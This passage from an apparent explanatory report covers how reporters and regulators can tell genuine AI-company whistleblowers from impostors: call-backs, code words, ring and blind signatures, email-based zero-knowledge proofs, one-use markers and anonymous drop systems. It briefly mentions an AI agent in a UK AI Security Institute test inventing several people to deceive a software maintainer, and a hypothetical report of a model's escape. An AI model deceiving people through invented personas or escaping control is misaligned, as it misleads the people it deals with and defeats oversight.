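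This helps a source whose reporter loses a phone or turns out to be an impostor. The impostor may know what the source said but has no signature to prove it. The same property is a problem for a source who needs evidence. If a manager at an AI company told an engineer on Signal to hide a failed test, the engineer couldn't use the app's cryptography to prove it to a regulator. An order sent by company email might have a DKIM signature, which could help prove it.

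In practice, deniability protects people less than the mathematics suggests. For *Is Cryptographic Deniability Sufficient?* (2023), Reitinger and colleagues asked 1,200 people to judge a denial in a courtroom scenario. Simply denying having written a message wasn't effective, but participants were much more likely to believe the denial if they had used a tool for forging screenshots, or had merely heard that one existed. An employer deciding whom to dismiss may be even easier to convince than a court, and a screenshot might be enough. The same screenshot could persuade a regulator to investigate the manager, so the engineer's evidence still has some value.

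### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Signatures rely on nobody being able to solve certain mathematical problems fast enough to forge one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say the flaws aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods.

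Each company put the statement on its own website, so a forger would have had to break into both sites. Readers can therefore be fairly sure who wrote it, but they can't examine the weaknesses.

Neither company named an algorithm, and neither did the NSA and two other US agencies when they said on 2 December that AI companies' discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use". The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's assurance seems to be about separate research Anthropic published on 30 November on the mathematics behind some of those standards.

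No official statement says whether any signature scheme in use is weaker than people thought. The NSA did tell operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. But according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the guidance doesn't say those methods are broken, and the government doesn't currently approve any of them for its national security systems.

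Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, went further and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. The government or the AI companies had briefed Cloudflare. Common signature schemes use one or the other, but his advice is a precaution and doesn't establish that anyone can forge a signature. Other experts have published guesses about which method is affected, but nobody in a position to know has confirmed one.

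The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA had also asked them to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. The joint statement didn't mention a request, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

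VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration asked for a pause and that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. According to VandeHei, they haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Replacements for today's signature schemes already exist. NIST approved two post-quantum signature standards in August 2024, according to IEEE's *Digital signatures*. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. A presidential order from June 2026 sets a 2031 deadline for signatures on the most important systems, Matishak and Martin report. A regulator or newsroom that starts signing its messages now would benefit from choosing software that can switch schemes easily.

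### Call-backs

An official who doubts a message can also check it by phone, as the FBI recommends. Similar checks exposed the impostor who used Robert Faturechi's name and helped Indian officials stop the hoax caller in 2008.

The number for a call-back has to come from somewhere the impostor can't control. A number in the message leads back to the impostor, and a web search may lead to a fake complaints centre. People who expect to work together can avoid both risks by exchanging numbers when they first meet, as METR's staff and an AI company's engineers could at the start of an evaluation. It's also safer to call back through a different channel from the one the message used, in case an intruder has taken over the account.

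The pranksters may have fooled the official who reportedly introduced them to OpenAI, so the introduction was no substitute for a call-back. OpenAI's staff would have learned more by contacting Ukraine's intelligence service through its embassy.

Call-backs work best for checking offices and people with public roles. An official who calls an AI company's switchboard to ask whether an anonymous engineer works there may expose the engineer. A source can call a newsroom more safely, but not on a work phone, since the employer may keep a record of the call.

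### Code words, second people and published rules

The FBI also advises families to agree on a secret word, so that they can recognise a cloned voice. Colleagues can do the same. They should agree on the word in person, and whoever receives a request should ask for the word rather than say it first. Once someone has said the word to a doubtful caller, the group needs a new one.

A shared memory can also work as a code word. In July 2024 an executive at the carmaker Ferrari took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and wanted help with a secret deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. This check works only between people who know each other, so it would have protected METR's regular contact at OpenAI better than an engineer whom METR had never met.

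An office can also require a second person to approve the release of anything confidential. If an impostor fools each of two people 30% of the time, and they judge independently, both will be fooled about 9% of the time. If the second person approves whatever the first does, the impostor will still succeed 30% of the time. The recipient also has to choose the second person, because an impostor can supply false confirmation. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used deepfakes to impersonate several colleagues.

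A public office can help people recognise impostors by announcing what its staff will never do. After people began posing as its Internet Crime Complaint Center, the FBI said that the centre never contacts individuals directly by phone, email or social media, and never asks for payment to recover lost money. Someone who knows this can reject an impostor without having to judge whether a voice or website is genuine. The European AI Office could similarly promise that its staff will write to whistleblowers only through its secure inbox and will never ask for a colleague's name. It would have to keep the promise without exception, because one genuine call that broke it would teach people to accept fake ones.

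There is less evidence on how well people follow such advice, and studies of phishing training aren't encouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation over eight months. Training lowered the rate at which they fell for simulated attacks by only about 2%. Checking a link for signs of fraud is harder than ringing a saved number, so people might follow a call-back rule more reliably. But impostors often claim to be in a hurry or ask for secrecy, and either can persuade someone not to call. An office can reduce that risk by making the call-back a required step, for example with a file system that won't release an incident report until a second official has recorded the call.

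### Credentials for humans and for AI agents

A regulator flooded with false reports may care less about who the senders are than about whether they are all different people. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed a way to check this without collecting names. A government or another trusted body would give each person at most one credential. The holder could prove to a website that they had one without revealing which. The website could recognise a returning user, but couldn't match that user with an account elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

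In the earlier illustration, someone sent an office 1,950 false reports in a month. If each credential allowed one report a month, the sender would need to borrow 1,950 credentials. That is an obstacle, though perhaps not a large one. If people lent theirs for $5 each, the sender would pay less than $10,000. A credential also shows only that a human holds it, so the owner of Acutus presumably could have got one and let software write the emails.

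Privacy is a serious objection, because people have to prove to the issuer that they are unique. The World project checks this by photographing people's irises, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in the country. A whistleblower would also have to believe that the issuer can't trace how they use the credential, and few people could check the mathematics themselves.

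The other main objection is that credentials could exclude people who lack identity documents. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Most engineers at AI companies have passports, but some of the contractors who label training data in poorer countries may not, and they can witness wrongdoing too. Adler and colleagues recognise both problems and suggest having several issuers, so that no single issuer decides who counts as a person. But someone could then get a credential from each, which would loosen the limit on fake senders.

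Other researchers want to identify AI agents instead. *IDs for AI Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an agent could carry an identifier linked to information about it, such as who is responsible for it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission, signed by the user, that states what the agent may do. An official who got a message from such an agent could check who it was acting for and whether that person had allowed it to write.

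Agents with honest owners would be the most likely to carry these credentials. The agent that invented several people to deceive a software maintainer during the UK AI Security Institute's test had no reason to show one, and the maintainer couldn't have told from a missing credential whether they were dealing with a human or a machine. Requiring every agent to carry one would also harm an employee who used an AI assistant to disguise their writing style, if the identifier could be traced to their account. That employee needs to prove that they work at the company, which neither kind of credential shows.

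## How can an insider prove they are genuine without giving a name?

Suppose an engineer named Ana wants to tell a reporter about a failed safety test at the AI company where she works. If she gives her name, the reporter can check that she works there, but anyone who gets hold of the reporter's notes will learn who she is. If she stays anonymous, the reporter can't easily tell her apart from the hoaxer who posed as a food-delivery engineer.

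Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, points out that a court may also force a reporter to reveal a source, so it's safer for the reporter to know no more than necessary. Trapp is an engineer at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, which has built tools with Psst, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers in technology companies and government. At first, the reporter only needs evidence that Ana works for the company. A badge or work email usually reveals her name too, but cryptographers have found ways to prove that someone belongs to a group without revealing who they are.

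### Signing as one of a group

*How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the *ring signature*, which shows that a member of a group signed a message but not which one. In the paper's example, Bob, a fictional cabinet member, wants to leak a story about the prime minister to a journalist. An ordinary digital signature would convince the journalist but identify Bob, while an anonymous message would give the journalist no proof that it came from a cabinet member. An older method, the group signature, requires a manager who issues special keys and can identify the signer, and that manager may answer to the prime minister.

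To make a ring signature, Bob needs only his own secret key and the other ministers' public keys. He doesn't need their permission, and they may never find out that he used their keys.

A toy version with three employees shows how this works. Ana's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, Ben's is 55 and 3, and Cho's is 85 and 3. Anyone can apply Ana's key to a number by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. Only Ana, with her secret key, can work backwards from a remainder to the number. Suppose the hash of her message is 39, and the remainders from the three keys must add up to 39.

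1. Ana picks random numbers for her colleagues, 2 for Ben and 3 for Cho.
2. She applies their public keys and gets remainders of 8 and 27, which add up to 35.
3. She therefore needs a remainder of 4 from her own key. Her secret key gives her the number that produces it, 16.
4. She sends the reporter the message, the three public keys and the numbers 16, 2 and 3.

The reporter applies the public keys, gets 4, 8 and 27, and sees that they add up to 39. But Ben could have produced the same signature by picking 16 and 3 at random and using his own secret key to find the 2. Cho could have produced it in the same way.

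Simple addition isn't secure enough for real use. Rivest and colleagues note that any whole number is the sum of nine cubes, so someone with no secret key could forge a signature for a ring of nine. Their scheme instead combines each remainder with the previous result and encrypts the combination with a key derived from the message. The signature is valid if the final result equals the starting value.

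Even someone with unlimited computing power could do no better than the reporter, who can only guess which member signed. If the flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 turned out to affect RSA, forgers might be able to produce new ring signatures, but they still couldn't identify who made old ones.

The reporter can also publish the signature for readers to check. A source who wants to leave less proof could add the reporter's public key to the ring. The reporter would still know that an employee had written the message but couldn't prove it to anyone else, as with a private chat on Signal. Naor's *Deniable Ring Authentication* develops a method for this purpose.

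Ring signatures are hard to use in practice mainly because everyone in the ring needs a public key, and few engineers have one for signing personal messages. A company could issue keys to all its staff. If it kept copies of the secret keys, it still couldn't discover who had made a ring signature, but it could forge one.

### Credentials from the employer

An *anonymous credential* lets someone prove that an issuer has vouched for them, without the issuer recognising them when they later use it. One way to create such a credential is with a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s. He compared it to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a page inside that the signer never sees.

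Suppose a company's public key is 33 and 3, its secret key is 7, and Ana wants it to sign the number 4. She picks a random number, 2, cubes it to get 8, and gives the company 4 × 8, or 32. The company raises 32 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which happens to be 32 again. Ana divides this by her random number and gets 16, the company's valid signature on 4. The company has seen neither the 4 nor the 16, so it won't recognise them if a reporter publishes them.

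Many newer credentials use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ana could prove that she holds a credential signed by the company without showing it, and she could do so repeatedly without anyone being able to link the uses.

A company that issues anonymous credentials to its staff decides who gets one. It could refuse to issue any, or leave out contractors and people it distrusts. It could also secretly use a different signing key for each employee, which would let it tell whose credential was used. To guard against this, employees would need to check that they all had the same public key. The company could also issue credentials to people who don't exist, then use them to send a regulator anonymous assurances that appear to come from its engineers. A regulator or trade union could issue the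 credentials instead, but it would need to find out who worked at the company.

### Proof from a work email

Most companies sign their outgoing email with DKIM, which helps mail providers catch forgeries. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can turn one of these emails into an anonymous proof. An insider gives the software a signed email from her work address. On her own computer, it checks the company's signature, extracts the part of the "From" address after the @, and produces a proof that it did both correctly. The reporter learns the company's domain but not the insider's name or the text of the email. On a recent laptop, the software took as little as 3.8 seconds to make a proof and about a fifth of a second to check one.

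But a customer who has received an email from the company also has a signed message from its domain. The Harvard lab's prototype therefore generates a random grocery list, which the employee sends from their work address to a personal one. Someone who has only received mail from the company won't have an email containing that list. The employee uploads the email to a server that checks it, so they apparently have to trust the server with their address, though a zero-knowledge proof could remove that need.

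The email also leaves a copy in the company's records. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, tells people who want to contact Psst not to use their work email, devices or networks. This is sensible advice, but an employee who sends themselves the list can't follow it completely. A grocery list looks innocent, but the lab has published its code, so a company could learn what to search for. An employee who obtained the proof months before seeing anything worth reporting would run less risk.

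Londhe and colleagues assume that the mail servers are honest. A company's server can sign an email in any employee's name, including an invented one, so the proof stops outsiders from posing as staff but not the company itself. Companies could also switch to the signatures proposed in *KeyForge* (2019), which still help to block spam but later stop counting as evidence. An old work email would then no longer prove that its owner had worked at the company. Matthew Green's idea of publishing old DKIM keys would have the same effect.

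Other proofs depend on an outside company. Trapp describes a browser tool that proves LinkedIn has verified someone's work email, without revealing the name on the account. It also works for former employees who verified their address before they left. Another prototype checks whether the person is on the employer's network, though visitors may be on it too. Trapp accepts some risk of error because lawyers or journalists will examine the reports later.

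At least one publicly available app, StealthNote, uses this kind of proof. It lets people post messages as an anonymous member of an organisation, using the signed record that Google creates when they log in with a work account. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) explains that the record includes a hash of the message, so nobody can attach the proof to different words. The user's browser hides their name and email address and reveals only the organisation's domain. According to BitDegree, early users came from cryptocurrency organisations and universities such as Columbia and Cornell, and most posted short greetings or messages supporting privacy tools. These posts show that the technology works, but they are a poor test of whether it can protect a whistleblower. Google also knows that the account logged in to the app, and an employer that manages the account may be able to find out.

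### From 3,000 suspects to 40

If Ana proves only that she works at a company with 3,000 staff, her anonymity set is 3,000 people, any of whom could be the source. But if she also sends the reporter an internal document, the company can narrow the set by looking up who had access to it. In the illustrative figures below, everyone who remains in the set is equally likely to be the source.

| What the company knows | Possible sources | Chance for each |
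|---|---|---|
| An employee sent the document | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| The source could open it | 40 | 2.5% |
| The source opened it in the week before the leak | 12 | 8.3% |

Writing style could narrow this further. If Ana's style made her five times as likely to be the author as each of the other 11, her chance would rise to 5 in 16, or about 31%. A manager might take her off a project on that evidence, though it wouldn't convince a court. This could happen even if the cryptography worked perfectly and revealed nothing about her beyond her employment.

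A ring signature lets Ana choose the group. She could list only the 40 people with access to the document, which would show the reporter that the source was one of them. The company can identify those 40 anyway, so a shorter list might add little risk for her and give the reporter better evidence. But if she knew the names of only 15 of them and listed those, she would be hidden among only 15 people instead of 40.

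The recipient's response can also expose a source. If a regulator audits a company two days after an employee reports it, the company may guess that someone reported it and roughly when. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) proposes making audits partly random, so that an audit could have happened without a report. One report can then change the probability of any pattern of audits by at most a set amount, δ. If δ is 0.1 and the company initially thinks it equally likely that an employee did or didn't file a particular report, it can guess correctly at most 55% of the time after watching the audits.

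The simplest method is to sometimes audit a company at random and otherwise audit the one with the most reports. Richter and Kusner proved that this hardly improves on chance. With ten companies and the same δ, the regulator would pick the most-reported company at most 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a random choice. Richter and Kusner get better results by adding random amounts to a running count of reports, particularly when one company has far more reports than the others.

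But the guarantee limits what a single report can achieve. With δ at 0.1, Ana's report could raise the chance of an audit by at most 10 percentage points. That may be acceptable for routine complaints, but not for a credible report from the only witness to a model's escape. An official would need to act on that report at once and protect the witness some other way, perhaps by asking several companies for the same records.

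### One report per credential

Rivest and colleagues' ring signatures hide whether two messages came from the same person. One employee could therefore send 500 reports that seemed to come from 500 colleagues. An office can prevent this by requiring each report to carry a one-use marker, which cryptographers call a *nullifier*. The sender's software might compute it by hashing a secret in the credential together with the name of the office and the month. A second report in the same month would produce the same marker, and the office could reject it. A report to another office would produce a different marker, so the two offices couldn't use the markers to link the reports.

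In the earlier illustration, an office received 1,950 false reports in a month and passed 195 of them to investigators. Suppose it now accepts one report a month per proof of employment, and an impostor has borrowed or stolen 20 proofs. The impostor can send only 20 reports a month, and about two will reach investigators. If all 50 genuine sources have proofs, 45 of their reports will also get through, and about 96% of the reports investigators receive will be genuine.

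Some genuine sources won't have a proof, though, or will be afraid to get one. If ten of the 50 can't use the system, the office loses ten warnings it used to receive. It could keep a separate queue for reports without proofs and read as many as it has time for. It should also let people answer questions about an existing report without using another month's allowance.

A limit doesn't restrain a company that issues its own credentials, because the company can issue as many as it likes. The office could make this harder by also requiring a personhood credential from an independent issuer, but sources would then have to trust one more organisation.

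Markers can also expose the sender. Londhe and colleagues warn that if the software computes a marker from an email, the receiving mail server may be able to link the marker to the user, because the server holds a copy of the email. If the email was sent from work, the company's server has a copy too. Using a secret that never leaves Ana's device would avoid this, but then someone would have to ensure that she couldn't create a second secret.

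Limiting how many reports each person can file can also protect sources, because each additional report in Richter and Kusner's system weakens that person's protection. With δ at 0.1, a company that starts with even odds could be right up to 70% of the time about someone who filed four reports, compared with 55% for someone who filed one.

### What anonymous channels check

Newsrooms and regulators already run channels that protect a source's anonymity, but these do little to show where the source works. SecureDrop, which many newsrooms use for anonymous tips, gives each source a random codename for logging in again. The newsroom can tell when someone uses the same codename again, but the codename doesn't show who that person is or where they work.

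In 2025 the Guardian launched Secure Messaging in its news app, using CoverDrop, a system developed with the University of Cambridge. *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) explains that every copy of the app regularly sends the newspaper an encrypted message of the same length. Nearly all of these are empty, so someone watching the network can't tell when a reader sends a real one.

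The source can be fairly sure of reaching the right reporter, because the Guardian supplies its reporters' public keys through the app. Sources don't have to copy a username from a web page, so an impostor couldn't intercept messages by taking over a username, as happened to The Intercept. A source who installed a fake Guardian app would not have this protection. The app also creates a random key for each source, which lets the reporter tell whether a message continues an earlier conversation. The key doesn't show that the source is genuine, because a hoaxer would get one in the same way.

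Hugenroth and colleagues interviewed five Guardian reporters and editors, who said that sources rarely remain completely anonymous to the reporter as an investigation continues, because the reporter has to check their claims. This may include confirming that a source works at the company they accuse. The app hides Ana from her employer while she makes contact, but she may still have to tell the reporter who she is, although a proof of employment could let her do so later.

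The European AI Office can also keep corresponding with an anonymous source through its two-way inbox, but the inbox does not establish that the source works at an AI company.

### Testing a source over time

When a source can return under the same key or codename, a reporter or official can test them with questions whose answers nobody outside the company knows yet, such as which project it will cancel next month or whether it will delay a release. The questioner doesn't need to know the answers in advance, because they can wait and compare what the source said with what happens.

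Suppose a real insider gets 80% of such predictions right and an impostor 30%, and the source initially seems as likely to be real as fake. If the source gets four unrelated predictions right, the odds that they are genuine rise to (0.8/0.3)⁴, or about 51 to 1. If they get three right and one wrong, the odds are only about 5 to 1. One mistake shouldn't end the conversation, because companies change their plans and a real insider will sometimes be wrong.

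This takes weeks, so it is unsuitable for a warning about immediate danger. At the Guardian, it would also be slower through SecureDrop than through the app, because a small technical team has to pass SecureDrop messages between sources and reporters. Predictions, like quiz answers, can also shrink Ana's anonymity set, so someone testing her should prefer plans that hundreds of employees know about and outsiders don't. The same key can also change hands, so a source who passed every test in March may have lost their phone by May.

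### Someone who vouches for the source

A source can reveal their identity to one trusted person, who confirms to others that the source is genuine. In early 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse to let the government use their AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous, and said all were verified as current employees. Nearly 900 people eventually signed, according to Fortune (2026).

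Readers of that letter had more assurance than readers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, whose named signers had to vouch for the six anonymous ones, but they still had to trust whoever checked the signatures. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported that the organisers said they were not affiliated with any AI company or political group. If each anonymous signer had supplied a proof of employment with a one-use marker, readers could have counted the employees themselves.

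A lawyer can do more than an organiser. Ana could show a lawyer her employment contract and ask them to tell a reporter only that she works on safety testing. The reporter would have no name to lose or hand over to a court, and legal privilege may protect what she told the lawyer. The lawyer could also warn her if a document would identify her. However, an AI-made contract might fool a lawyer who didn't check it.

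Psst offers this kind of help for free. It received about 100 requests in its first year, including 55 from people who used its encrypted "safe", according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Most new clients wanted to stay anonymous. An employee can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately, or leave information in the safe until a colleague reports something similar. Psst explains that its lawyers currently look for matches by hand, using tags such as the organisation's name and the type of concern. They decrypt two reports only when a likely match needs confirming, then contact each person separately. They had found at least one match by the time GIJN wrote.

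The Harvard lab has built a prototype that would match reports automatically. It encrypts each report and splits it into fragments stored on independent servers, so no single server can read it. The servers release the fragments to the intended recipient only when enough matching reports arrive, so nobody has to be the first to speak.

However, an impostor acting for the company could exploit matching by filing a false report with the tags "Company X" and "AI safety", hoping to match a real one. The match wouldn't reveal the real source, because only the recipient can read the reports. But TIME reports that Psst can introduce the two people if both agree, and an impostor would agree. Proof of employment wouldn't expose an impostor who really worked for the company, perhaps in its security department. Psst's lawyers would have to investigate the second person before introducing them to the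 first.

Psst's lawyers are also worth impersonating, because people tell them things they wouldn't tell a reporter. The Psst directory marks its two founders' accounts as "Verified", which helps people who are already on the real site, but an impostor could copy the site along with the badge. An impostor could also pose as a real lawyer, as the fraudsters in Cambodia did. To check, a source can call the lawyer's office at the number listed in the official bar register. A reporter should make the same call when a lawyer vouches for an anonymous engineer.
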